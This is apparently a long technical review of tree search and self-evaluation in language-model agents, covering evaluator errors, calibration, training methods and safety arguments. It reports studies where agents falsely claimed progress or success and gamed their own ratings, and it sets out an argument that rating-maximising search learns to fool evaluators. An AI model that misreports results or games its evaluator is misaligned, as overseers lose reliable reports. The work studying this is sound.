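The evaluator's scores were less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues suggest that tree search does badly because it relies on the early scores, while choosing among finished solutions does not. Monte Carlo tree search may have held up because this version scored only finished solutions.

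#### Larger budgets with self-evaluation

In a translation experiment, Xu and colleagues had models score their own revisions over ten rounds. The scores increasingly overstated quality, as expected from the optimizer's curse, but true quality did not measurably improve. Because self-refinement follows a single draft, the experiment shows how repeated selection affects the score, but not the effect of giving a search more branches to choose from.

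In published tree searches with self-evaluation, more search has usually helped. Tree of Thoughts did better keeping five states per level than one, and RAP did better with ten iterations than one. But these searches were small, and keeping more states makes selection less strict, so neither result rules out a decline with hundreds of candidates per step.

The experiments with trained evaluators can't settle that either. A model not trained as an evaluator may make more errors than the evaluators Yu and colleagues used, so its results might level off sooner. But those evaluators were all based on models with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model may make so few errors that the decline would begin only at search budgets too expensive to be practical.

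### Where more search keeps helping

With a reliable goal test, extra attempts can't lead the agent to accept a wrong plan. Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo methods often gain 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in maths and programming, where a program can check the result. In greedy decoding, the model writes a single answer from its most probable tokens, so part of the gain may come from trying more than once. A poor heuristic can still waste the search budget, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where any correct solution the search found counted as a success.

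A better training target can also move the point at which extra search stops helping. In the beam-search experiment by Zhou, Cao and Ye, raising the number of candidates from 4 to 100 hurt the results only with the evaluator trained on step correctness. Stricter selection makes whatever the score rewards more common, so it is not harmful in itself.

### Limits on selection pressure

#### Stopping early

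An agent can limit these errors by giving up before it finds a plan that passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had models write up to 200 programs for each task and accepted the first one that passed a set of tests. People wrote the tests, so the evaluator was neither the proposer nor a trained model. A larger set of hidden tests then showed which accepted programs were wrong.

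The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. This is because models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a model has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. On the easy tasks, each attempt is correct 90% of the time and wrong programs never pass. On the hard tasks, each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing. A correct program earns 1 point, and an accepted wrong one loses 4. The expected total is 70.6 points with one attempt per task, 76.4 with two, and 75.8 with three. With unlimited attempts it falls to 33.3, because the model eventually accepts a program for every hard task and two thirds of those programs are wrong.

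Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program cost four times what a correct one was worth, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computation was free. In general, if a wrong plan costs c times what a correct one is worth, accepting a plan pays only if its chance of being correct is above

c / (1 + c),

which is 80% when c is 4. To apply this rule, the agent needs to know how often accepted plans are correct, and an overconfident self-assigned value would make it accept too much.

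Stopping early doesn't help if the stopping rule relies on the scores it is meant to guard against. Cinquin and colleagues tried a rule that generates another option only while the expected improvement in score justifies the extra computation. This can save computation, but the rule is still designed to find the highest score, and its two versions reached 70.5% and 71.4%.

#### Penalising uncertainty

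Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high estimates down. Suppose plans have an average quality of zero with a standard deviation of one, and the error in a score has a standard deviation of σ. With normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

score / (1 + σ²).

With σ = 1, this halves every score, so the average score of the highest-scoring of 100 plans falls from 3.55 to 1.77, which matches its average true quality. The correction removes the overestimate but doesn't change the ranking, so the search returns the same plan.

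Correcting the scores changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. If plan A scores 3 with σ = 1 and plan B scores 4 with σ = 2, their corrected estimates are 1.5 and 0.8, so the choice switches from B to A. In a tree, the search would discount the scores of early states more heavily when comparing them with later ones. But σ is hard to estimate, because scoring a state several times shows how much the scores vary but not the bias they share.

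UCT's bonus for states with few visits and a penalty for uncertainty suit different decisions. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends using the search to investigate the options that look best, and penalising any remaining uncertainty in the final choice. Returning the most visited plan is a rough way to apply such a penalty, although in RAP the plan with the highest reward often worked better.

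#### Choosing at random among good plans

An agent can choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of plans instead of taking the top one, which is called quantilisation. If one plan in 1,000 is a trap, the agent picks a trap only 1% of the time, no matter how many plans it compares. With a large number of plans, the average true quality of its choice is about 1.23, which is higher than the 0.84 from taking the top plan among 1,000 but lower than the 1.60 from taking the top plan among 100. If there are no traps, quantilisation only lowers the quality of the choice.

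Yu and colleagues tested a softer selection rule in beam search. They sampled which partial solutions to keep, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ), instead of keeping the top scorers. With sampling, at least one valid partial solution survived a step more often. The increase was 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points on primary-school maths and 2.8 to 6.1 points on MATH, depending on τ. On types of problem missing from the evaluator's training, it was 5.3 to 11.8 points.

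At their highest setting, τ = 10, the evaluator's scores barely affected the draw. If scores run from 0 to 1, a state with the top score is only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with the bottom score. This nearly random selection kept a valid state more often than selecting by score did, which suggests that the evaluator's top choices tended to share the same mistakes. But variety helps on this measure, because only one of the eight surviving states has to be valid, and Yu and colleagues did not report whether the full search solved more problems.

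Any such limit also has to apply to the whole plan. Choosing at random from the top tenth of plans makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was under the proposer, but choosing from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a plan ten billion times as likely. To keep the whole plan within a factor of ten, the search would have to choose from the top 79% at each step, which leaves the evaluator little influence over any single step.

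## What makes self-assigned values more reliable?

Less strict selection limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't improve the score. How to improve it depends on the cause. An evaluator may lack a fact, misjudge where a step leads, use the wrong scale, or give a different score each time. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

### Supplying missing facts

An agent can sometimes get facts that its evaluator lacks. LATS, for example, waits for the environment's response before scoring a state. In the tests described earlier, checking whether programs ran raised CodeLlama-13B's discrimination accuracy on Bird by almost 30 points, and sound checkers improved GPT-4's results on every task that Stechly and colleagues tried.

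Many goals have no such check, because success depends on how the world responds. Park and Choi (2026) tested one such goal in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* An agent edited the sign-up pages of a web app, one change per cycle, to attract more sign-ups. A simulator that the agent couldn't reach calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the pages: whether they had a clear button, their size, the number of steps the user had to complete, and the length of the text. After each change, an evaluator either accepted it or restored the previous version.

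All three versions used the same agent, but the evaluator had different information in each. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second used a stronger model as a judge, which read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. The judge was instructed to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could put users off. The third accepted a change only if the simulator recorded more sign-ups. The pages averaged 33.3 sign-ups at the start.

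| Basis for accepting a change | Accepted changes that didn't help | Helpful changes rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge reading the files | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External record | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so its reports contained no information about which changes had worked. The zeros for the external record follow from its acceptance rule, so the judge's poor results are more informative. The judge accepted four of the ten changes that didn't help and rejected three of the eight that did. In one cycle, it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean improvement, but the larger page lost 23 sign-ups.

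A second task suggests that the judge mainly lacked information. In this task, the pages had to meet five requirements visible in the files, such as including an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge no longer accepted any unhelpful changes. When the agent's own report was used instead, half of the accepted changes were still unhelpful, because nothing checked the agent's claims against the requirements.

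The external record also didn't need to be detailed. When the agent learned only whether each change had passed, and not the number of sign-ups, it finished with 110.0 sign-ups instead of 113.0.

This was a small pilot, with three runs of six cycles for each evaluator on each task. Park and Choi acknowledge that different weights in the simulator would change the size of the effect. Real sign-ups are noisy and slow to arrive, so a rule that accepts only measured increases could reject good changes by chance.

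An external record can also measure the wrong thing. In one cycle, the agent removed a verification step, which added seven sign-ups. The judge rejected the change because it would mostly add unverified users, but a rule based on sign-ups alone would have accepted it.

The experiment followed a single line of changes, whereas a tree search has to score many alternatives. Comparing ten versions of a page would take ten measurements, and some actions can't be undone. In WebShop, for example, LATS has to press "Buy Now" to get feedback on its choice of product. It can do that freely on a test site but not with a customer's money. Even when testing is easy, a result shows only what has happened so far, and the evaluator still has to predict whether an unfinished plan can reach the goal.

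### Training the evaluator to look ahead

Self-Taught Lookahead is a method for improving that prediction without labelled outcomes. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, train a language model to imagine the next step before it scores a state. The procedure has five stages:

1. The proposer and the current evaluator carry out a tree search on some training tasks.
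2. At each state the search visits, the proposer suggests several actions. The environment carries them out, and the evaluator scores the resulting states.
3. The program takes the highest of these scores as the new target value for the original state.
4. It writes a training example containing the best action, the state that followed, the evaluator's reason for scoring that state as it did, and the target value.
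5. Fine-tuning teaches the original model to produce this text from the earlier state alone.

In symbols, the target for state s is

y(s) = γ × max V(s′),

where s′ ranges over the states that the suggested actions lead to, V is the current evaluator's score, and γ is a discount of at most 1. Suppose the evaluator gives a page of search results 4 out of 10, but clicking on the third product leads to a page that it scores at 8. With γ = 1, the target for the results page becomes 8. After training, the evaluator should be able to look at a similar page, predict which product to click and what will appear, and score the page accordingly, without opening the product page.

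On WebShop, Mendes and Ritter trained Llama-3.1-8B on nearly 1,500 examples from 50 shopping tasks. They then used it in a greedy search, which takes the highest-scoring action at each step. The table shows success rates on 500 new tasks. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it in any of three attempts.

| Evaluator | GPT-3.5 as proposer | GPT-4o as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4% | 25.8% |
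| DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, 8B version | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after Self-Taught Lookahead | 36.6% | 40.6% |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o as an evaluator when GPT-4o was the proposer. When GPT-3.5 was the proposer, the trained model scored four points lower than GPT-4o, which could be chance, but met slightly more of the customers' requirements on average (72.8% against 71.5%). The small DeepSeek-R1 model was no better than the untrained Llama, so general training in reasoning didn't have the same effect.

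With GPT-3.5 as the proposer, the search cost about a tenth as much as the same search with GPT-4o as the evaluator, and 1/37 as much as LATS. These figures exclude the cost of training the evaluator. The search also visited half as many pages as LATS and never had to buy anything to get a score. On the 50 tasks used to test LATS, it succeeded on 46% and LATS on 38%, a difference of four tasks.

Training the evaluator on written reasons seems to help. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 30% with the untrained evaluator, 34% after training on the target values alone, 32% after training on the values, actions and resulting states, and 42% when the reasons were added. All these rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test on 50 tasks, so only the gain from adding the reasons is more than a task or two.

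#### What grounds the values without outcome labels?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a similar update includes the actual reward r for an action:

V(s) = max [r + γ × V(s′)].

Self-Taught Lookahead leaves out the reward r, so its target depends only on the evaluator's other scores. If the discount factor γ is 1, an evaluator that gave every state 8 out of 10 would satisfy the rule, because the best next state would also score 8. The training can therefore make neighbouring states' scores consistent even when they are all wrong.

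The method still gets useful information from the environment, which shows what each action leads to, and from the evaluator's judgements of later states, which are often more accurate because less remains to be predicted. In Game of 24, it is hard to tell whether four numbers can make 24 but easy to tell whether the last remaining number is 24. Each round of training can pass that information back one step.

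Mendes and Ritter's results on Game of 24 fit this account. They used GPT-4o as the proposer and trained Llama-3.1-8B as the evaluator for four rounds of 25 puzzles. The final evaluator matched or beat GPT-4o in that role, but success on unseen puzzles fell before it rose. They suggest that the early versions had learned from too few examples and had not yet benefited from the more accurate scores of final states.

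On WebShop, however, a second round of training reduced the success rate to 26.0%, about the same as before any training. The model now had to imagine two steps ahead, and its second imagined page often didn't match the real site.

Taking the highest score also brings back the optimizer's curse, so the evaluator learns an inflated value that another round could inflate further. Consistent mistakes can carry over too. If an evaluator were wrong about which day a museum closes, its successor would learn the same error unless a later page showed the real opening hours.

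The conference version of *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* reports that the method also works for questions that require several facts. The proposer and evaluator could be different models in all these experiments, so the results show that an evaluator can learn from its own scores but do not show that a proposer gets better at judging its own plans.

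### Inferring step values from known answers

If the final answers to the training problems are known, they can be used to tie the values to outcomes, which Self-Taught Lookahead does not do. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) uses tree search to turn a known final answer into a value for each step, so nobody has to label the steps by hand.

The proposer first explores many solutions to a problem. The program discards the unfinished branches and compares the final answers of the others with the known one. It counts a step as right if at least one branch that continues from it reaches the correct answer. It also finds m, the smallest number of further steps needed to get there. The value after step k is

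v_k = max(v_(k−1) ± (1 − v_(k−1)) / (m + 1), 0),

with a plus sign for a right step and a minus sign for a wrong one. The starting value is 0.

Suppose the shortest correct solution has three steps. After the first step, two steps remain (m = 2), so the value is 1/3. The second step raises it to 2/3, and the third raises it to 1. If the proposer takes a wrong second step instead, m stays at 2 and the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9. A separate evaluator learns to predict these values from partial solutions, while the proposer learns from the correct solutions. The improved pair then searches again and produces new training data.

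These values measure progress rather than the probability of success defined at the start. The first of three correct steps gets 1/3 even if the proposer would always finish correctly from there. A step also gets the same credit whether 1 or 49 of 50 continuations succeed. A threshold on these values would therefore tend to prune early states merely because they are early.

The labels can also be wrong. A proposer may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which makes the faulty steps look right, or the search may miss the correct continuation of a good step.

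The trained evaluator improved the search. On the MATH benchmark, ReST-MCTS reached 48.5% after more than one round of training, while choosing the most common answer reached 42.5% with a similar number of tokens. After only one round, ReST-MCTS had not consistently outperformed that method. On university-level science problems, with GPT-3.5 as the proposer, it scored 10.1%, compared with 8.4% for Tree of Thoughts and 6.9% for chain of thought.

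Zhang and colleagues list programming tasks, agent tasks, and tasks without known answers as open problems for the method. A plan for a business trip or an essay has no answer key, so training an evaluator this way would require another measure of success.

### Correcting the scale

An evaluator may rank states well but score them all too high. A developer who has records of past searches can correct this by replacing each score with the success rate of earlier states that had the same score. If states scored at 0.9 succeeded 40% of the time, 0.9 becomes 0.4. This makes thresholds and budgets more sensible, but it doesn't change the order of the states as long as higher scores corresponded to higher success rates. The records also have to come from the same proposer, since a state's value depends on which proposer continues from it.

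*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the correction into training with MISE, a method for reinforcement learning rather than tree search. An agent attempts a task in a text environment, such as finding ingredients and cooking a meal. The same model then reads the whole attempt and rates each action as useful or not. The agent gets a reward for actions rated useful as well as for points scored in the environment, so it can learn even when points are rare.

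The model also gets a reward for rating itself realistically:

r = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × |p_real − p_self|, 0, 1) − 1.

Here p_real is the share of the available points that the agent scored, p_self is the share of its actions that it rated useful, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent scores 70% of the points. If it rates 80% of its actions useful, the gap is 0.1 and the reward is 1, the maximum. If it rates only 35% useful, the gap is 0.35 and the reward is 0. A gap of 0.6 or more gives a reward of −1.

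In the main example of what can go wrong without this reward, LLaMA3-8B rated the command that lists what the agent is carrying as useful in 81% of cases. Checking the inventory rarely helps the agent make a meal, but when the agent learned from the uncorrected ratings, it checked its inventory more and more.

| Training of LLaMA3-8B | Inventory checks, share of all actions | Accuracy of self-ratings | Success on new cooking tasks |
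|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 67.3% | 17.2% |
| Environment points and self-ratings | 24.3% | 65.9% | 25.6% |
| The same, with the calibration reward | 14.3% | 72.3% | 28.9% |

Yao, Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the self-ratings on 764 human-labelled actions. The calibration reward improved the ratings and the agent's results, but the trained agent still checked its inventory more often than the original model. Across three text environments, the average success rate was 23.1% without training, 27.4% with uncorrected ratings and 30.5% with the calibration reward. On the cooking tasks, replacing the ratings with random ones reduced success to 19.0%, and reversing them reduced it to 0.2%.

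The calibration reward can't identify which ratings are wrong, because it compares only two averages. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, five of them inventory checks, and scores half the points. The agent would get the full calibration reward for rating the inventory checks useful and the five real steps useless. Correcting individual ratings would require feedback on individual actions.

The model also sees the rest of the attempt when it rates its actions. A tree search needs a forecast before the outcome is known, and Yao, Huang and colleagues did not test whether better hindsight leads to better forecasts. In Hathidara's experiment, training a model to forecast its own results improved its calibration but did not make it detectably better at comparing attempts at the same task.

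### Changing the judgement

Developers can also change the question, the number of verdicts or the model that gives them. None of these changes requires training, so they are easier to add to an existing search.

#### Better questions and comparisons

A clearer scale can make scores more consistent, and Mendes and Ritter found the one in their WebShop prompt crucial for this. Each number stands for a stated likelihood of eventually buying the right product, from low at 2 to certain at 10. The scale also directs the evaluator to judge the plan's prospects instead of its correctness so far.

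Comparing states directly removes the need for a scale, and any tendency to overrate every plan equally cancels out. Beam search kept improving up to 100 candidates with Zhou, Cao and Ye's evaluator, which learned from comparisons between partial solutions. But comparing every pair takes 10 comparisons for five states and 190 for twenty, and twice as many if the program repeats each one in reverse order to control for position. The resulting ranking doesn't show whether the best plan is good enough, so the search can't use it to decide when to stop. Comparison also doesn't correct a false belief that favours one plan.

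#### Several verdicts on the same state

Taking several verdicts reduces random variation, but how the program combines them can matter as much as how many it takes. Tree of Thoughts adds its three verdicts, so a single "sure" can outweigh the other two. For the same game, Mendes and Ritter take the median instead. In the earlier example, where the model wrongly rates a dead end "sure" in one verdict out of ten, using the median lowers the chance of a misleadingly high score from 27% to 2.8%.

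The median can underrate a solvable state when the solution is hard to spot. Suppose the model finds the solution, and so rates the state "sure", 40% of the time. At least one of three verdicts is then "sure" 78% of the time, but the median is "sure" only 35% of the time. The median still makes more sense than adding the verdicts, unless each "sure" comes with an equation that the program can check, in which case adding is better.

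Neither method removes a consistent bias. Three verdicts also take three times as many calls as one, at every state in the tree.

#### A different evaluator

Using another model as the evaluator can reduce the errors that the proposer and evaluator share. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in tests on finished answers when a different model checked them. But the other model has to be good at judging. In the WebShop results above, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o as the judge of GPT-3.5's plans raised the success rate from 35.6% to 40.6%. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the untrained Llama model lowered the rate to 26.4%, even though Llama came from a different developer and its mistakes were presumably more independent of GPT-3.5's.

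The same results allow a larger version of the earlier check on Game of 24. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o judged its own plans, the success rates were 35.6% and 40.8%, an average of 38.2%. When each judged the other's plans, the rates were 40.6% and 38.8%, an average of 39.7%. After a rough correction for ability, self-evaluation lowered the success rate by about 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about four points. The evaluator's accuracy mattered more here than whether it had also proposed the plans.

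Park and Choi's experiment showed that a stronger judge can't supply facts missing from its input. They also describe a 2026 study by Advani of agents that confidently reported success when the environment showed failure. Advani tried five judges with five prompts, and no combination reliably detected these false reports. However, Park and Choi cite a 2025 study by Gabor and colleagues in which a judge was very good at detecting cheating in programming tasks, where the evidence is in the code.

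#### Several evaluators

A majority vote among evaluators can correct a mistake that only one of them makes. If three evaluators are each wrong about 20% of states, independently, the majority is wrong about 10.4%. If a shared misconception instead makes all three wrong about the same 10% of states, and their remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 13.1%. Adding more evaluators with that misconception can reduce this only to 10%, while the compute required grows in proportion to their number.

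A panel is most useful if its members have different training or different information. If two members are wrong about which day the museum closes and a third looks it up, a majority vote would still choose the bad plan, so the program should give evidence more weight than opinion.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error that remains | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or checking the plan | False claims about results that a program can test | Misjudged prospects of unfinished plans | A sound test and actions that are safe to try |
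| External records | Reported progress that didn't happen | Measuring the wrong thing, noise and delay | A measurable outcome that the agent can't alter |
| Self-Taught Lookahead | Failure to foresee the next step | Consistent mistakes about later states | A working environment and fine-tuning |
| ReST-MCTS | Misjudging which steps lead to the answer | Credit for lucky solutions, and good steps whose solutions the search missed | Problems with known answers, many searches and training |
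| Replacing scores with past success rates | Scores that are too high or too low overall | Wrong order of states | Outcomes of past searches with the same proposer |
| Rewarding realistic self-ratings | General over-optimism about an attempt | Wrong ratings of individual actions | Points from the environment and reinforcement learning |
| Comparing states | Equal strictness or leniency towards all plans | False beliefs that favour one plan, and no common scale | More calls as the number of states grows |
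| Several verdicts from one model | Random variation | Consistent bias | Several calls for each state |
| A different evaluator | Some errors shared with the proposer | Its own errors and those common to both models | A second model that judges at least as well |
| Several evaluators | Errors made by only one of them | Errors common to most of them | Calls to every evaluator for each state |

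## What is the agent optimising when the objective is a model's judgement?

A chess program's evaluation function is only a heuristic. It may misjudge a position, but the rules still determine who has won. The search objective is the quantity used to choose which plan the search returns. In some language-model agents, one model's judgement is both the heuristic and the objective, so an error in that judgement changes what the agent is optimising.

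### What can reject a bad plan?

Let S(p) be the model's score for a finished plan p, and let G(p) be a goal test that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent has an independent goal test, it returns a plan only when G(p) = 1, so a wrong score can't turn a failure into a success. If the test covers only some of what matters, the model's judgement determines the rest. If there is no test, the agent returns

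p* = the plan with the highest S(p) among those it has generated,

and S is the objective.

LATS has an independent goal test on HotPotQA, where the environment checks each answer against a stored one. Zhou and colleagues chose this set-up to study how well agents use good feedback. Even an evaluator that gave every wrong answer full marks could at most use up the 50 attempts.

The benchmark provides this test, however. People who ask real questions rarely have an answer to check against, and without one the same agent would have to submit the answer it rated highest. Three of the maths systems in Sharon's survey of tree-search designs have this limitation. Their researchers checked the results against reference answers that the agent could not have consulted during the search.

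#### Tests that the model writes

On programming tasks, LATS can partly check each candidate program by running it on tests that the model has written. The model writes these tests from the function's description, and each pairs an input with the output the function should return. On the HumanEval benchmark, Zhou and colleagues used six tests per problem with GPT-3.5 and four with GPT-4. The reward is the share of these tests that the program passes. The benchmark's own tests, which average 7.7 per problem, are run only after the search has ended and the agent has chosen a program.

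The computer runs each program, but the model writes the tests that specify what the program should return. One function in Zhou and colleagues' prompts must find the smallest sum of any non-empty run of neighbouring numbers in a list. For the list 2, 3, the right answer is 2. If the model overlooks the word "non-empty", it may write a test that expects 0, the sum of an empty run. A correct program would then fail the test, while one containing the same mistake would pass.

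If each test independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, a correct program would fail at least one of four tests on 34% of problems, and at least one of six on 47%.

The model's rating can also outweigh the tests. Suppose program A passes all four tests and the model rates it 6 out of 10, while program B passes three tests and gets 10. Each appears once among five samples, so both have an agreement score of 0.2. With LATS's weight of 0.8 on the rating, A's initial value is 0.52 and B's is 0.84. Averaging these values with the test rewards gives (0.52 + 1) / 2 = 0.76 for A and (0.84 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.795 for B. Under the published formulas, a search that had not already stopped at A would return B.

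#### No test at all

In creative writing, Tree of Thoughts has no test of quality and returns the passage that wins the model's vote. A program could check that each paragraph ends with the required sentence, but Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 already met this requirement most of the time. Sharon describes pruning in this task as unsound because it discards passages for ranking lower rather than for being invalid.

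Newer agents that search documents or websites can be in the same position. Li, Deng and colleagues' research agent writes its answer once the model's score reaches a threshold. Mendes and Ritter's WebShop agent has no safeguard against buying the wrong product except the evaluator's score.

| Agent and task | What can reject a finished plan | What the model's judgement determines |
|---|---|---|
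| LATS, HotPotQA | The benchmark's stored answer | Which answers the agent tries, and in what order |
| LATS, programming | Tests written by the model | The results the tests expect, and much of the choice between programs |
| Tree of Thoughts, creative writing | Nothing | Which passage the agent returns |
| Li, Deng and colleagues' agent, research questions | Nothing | Which documents the agent looks for, and when it stops |
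| Mendes and Ritter's agent, WebShop | Nothing | Which product the agent buys |

Some agents lack a goal test only because their designers didn't include one. Tree of Thoughts, for example, has none in Game of 24, although code could easily check the equation.

### A judgement is not a fixed target

A search normally maximises a fixed function, which gives the same plan the same score every time. A language model's score for a plan also depends on the wording of the prompt, the other candidates, random sampling and whatever else is in the context.

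The wording of the evaluation prompt can introduce preferences that the user never expressed. In LATS's prompt for HotPotQA, a worked example gives 10 out of 10 to an agent that begins by looking up one magazine, partly on the grounds that simple searches for a single thing are better. An evaluator that follows this example may mark down a broader search even when the question calls for one. Mendes and Ritter's WebShop scale rates how likely the agent is to eventually buy the right product, whereas the LATS prompt for HotPotQA is about whether the steps so far are correct. The same unfinished attempt could score well on one scale and badly on the other.

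Which state scores higher also depends on how the formula weights the model's rating against the agreement score. Suppose one state has a rating of 0.9 and an agreement score of 0.2, and another has 0.7 and 0.6. With the equal weights that LATS uses for HotPotQA, the second state scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.55. With the weights for WebShop, the first does, by 0.76 to 0.68. On Game of 24, Zhou and colleagues reported success rates of 44% with equal weights and 40% with the rating alone, a difference of two games out of 50.

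#### Sampling

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt could produce different replies. Suppose the model prefers plan A to plan B in 60% of its votes. With five votes, A would win 68% of the time, and two runs of the same search would disagree 43% of the time.

Random variation also makes a quality threshold unreliable. When GPT-4 graded the same passage for coherence five times, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.56 on a ten-point scale. Suppose an agent keeps writing passages that deserve a 7 and accepts any that score at least 8. If the scores are normally distributed, each passage has about a 4% chance of acceptance. After 20 passages, the chance that the agent has accepted at least one is 53%, although none is better than the rest.

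#### Order and competition

If a model tends to favour the plan listed first, taking more votes can increase that plan's advantage. Suppose two plans are equally good, but the model chooses the first one 70% of the time. With five votes in the same order, the first plan wins 84% of the time. Shuffling the order before each vote would remove the advantage. Yao and colleagues randomised the order of the passages for their human judges, but they do not describe doing the same for the model's votes.

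The result can even depend on plans that lose. Suppose plan A would beat plan B by 60% of votes to 40%, and the proposer then adds a near-copy of A. If the two similar plans split A's votes evenly, they get 30% each, and B becomes the most likely winner even though neither A nor B has changed.

#### Reflections

In LATS, reflections on failed attempts also change the evaluator's prompt during the search. A HotPotQA search with 50 attempts could use up to 50 versions of the prompt, so the state with the highest stored value might not be the best under any single version.

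This does limited harm on HotPotQA, where the stored answer determines success. Without such a test, the plan the agent returns could depend on which mistakes it happened to make first. A developer could score all the finished plans again with one prompt, several samples and shuffled orders. That would give a steadier target, but it would still depend on the prompt's wording.

### Does a search for high scores also find mistakes?

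AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. One argument in the field is that nobody should build an agent to find plans that an evaluator will rate highly:

1. The agent's objective is to find the plan with the highest rating.
2. A plan's rating is different from its quality, and any realistic evaluator will overrate some bad plans.
3. A bad plan with a very high rating meets the agent's objective as well as a good plan does, or better.
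4. The better the agent becomes at meeting its objective, the better it therefore becomes at finding plans that fool the evaluator.

A more capable evaluator makes it harder to find bad plans that it rates highly, but an agent whose planning aims at the rating itself still has a reason to look for them. This incentive goes beyond the optimizer's curse, which requires only a choice between imperfect estimates. Someone who thinks of three holidays and books the one that sounds best is using a rating, but she isn't looking for a way to feel good about a bad holiday.

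Tree of Thoughts resembles both in part. The search program only maximises a score, but it can choose only from what the proposer has written. The proposer's prompt contains the task but not the score, so no part of the system devises text to get a high score from the evaluator.

LATS is closer to the kind of agent in the argument, because the model receives the reward as input when it writes the reflections that guide its next attempts. This is useful if the reward reflects real success, but if the reward were only the model's own rating, the reflections would become advice on getting a better rating.

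Training can have a similar effect without reflections. Yao, Huang and colleagues' agent, for example, learned from its own ratings to keep checking its inventory. Training made this habit more common because the evaluator overrated it, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

#### Are real searches too small for this to matter?

One reply is that these agents compare too few plans to find many that fool the evaluator. The creative writing search compares ten texts. LATS tries at most 40 programs on each programming problem. On HotPotQA, with a limit of 50 attempts, it expanded an average of 67 states on the questions it solved. If one candidate in 1,000 fooled the evaluator, the chance of finding at least one would be 1% among ten texts, 4% among 40 programs and 6% among 67 states.

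This makes rare traps less worrying at current budgets. But Zhou and colleagues expect computation to become cheaper, and Yu and colleagues found that searches with trained evaluators did worse than independent attempts at budgets of only 32 solutions. A small search also doesn't protect against common errors. If half of all plans rest on a false assumption that the evaluator fails to detect, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the first two does.

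#### Does an ordinary proposer make the search safe?

Another reply is that the proposer generates plans only to do the task. Plans that exploit an obscure weakness in the evaluator should therefore be rare, and rarer than they would be from an agent that designs its plans around the evaluator.

A plan can mislead an evaluator by accident, as CodeLlama-13B's broken programs did when they came with an English explanation. Selection at every step can also produce a plan that the proposer would almost never write in one attempt.

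The proposer may also have learned to produce what a judge rates highly before the search begins, because developers often train language models on people's ratings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two examples of the effects of such training in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A robot meant to grasp a ball learned to hover its arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people assessing it. Language models trained on human feedback tend to tailor their answers to the views they predict the user holds. If the evaluator has learned the same preferences as those human raters, an ordinary proposer may already be good at satisfying them.

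### Do goals in plain language solve the problem?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are philosophers who argue that language agents are safer than many other kinds of AI. By a language agent they mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue a goal written in ordinary words. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Much of the danger from advanced AI comes from the difficulty of giving a system the right goal and understanding what it is doing.
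2. A language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, and its program determines how the model uses them.
3. The model can interpret a goal with common sense, so nobody has to express it as a mathematical reward.
4. People can read the sentences to find out what the agent is planning and why.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents should lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by roughly a factor of ten. They add that the argument doesn't require the agents to have real beliefs or desires, only to behave as though they do.

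In one example, designers wanted a robot to stack a red brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. A language agent would instead get the instruction in English, and its model would judge that flipping the brick isn't stacking it.

Their main examples are the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each day, a language model writes a plan for each character, based on the character's goals and memories, and revises it as events unfold. These agents don't search a tree of alternative plans for the one with the highest score.

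Tree search brings back a mathematical objective. The user may still state the goal in English, but the program maximises a number that the evaluator produces from it. In the WebShop prompt, for example, a $100 purchase that breaks the $30 limit scores 5 out of 10. If every other attempt scores 4, the search will rank that purchase highest, even if the model understands the limit. The model's common sense makes a sensible score more likely, but it affects the search only through that score.

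#### Reading the reasons

Yao et al. and Zhou et al. both present readable reasoning as a safety benefit of tree search. It lets a person see the alternatives, their scores and the stated reason for each score, whereas a trained value network provides only a single number. If an evaluator's explanation includes the claim that a museum closes on Tuesdays, someone can check the opening hours.

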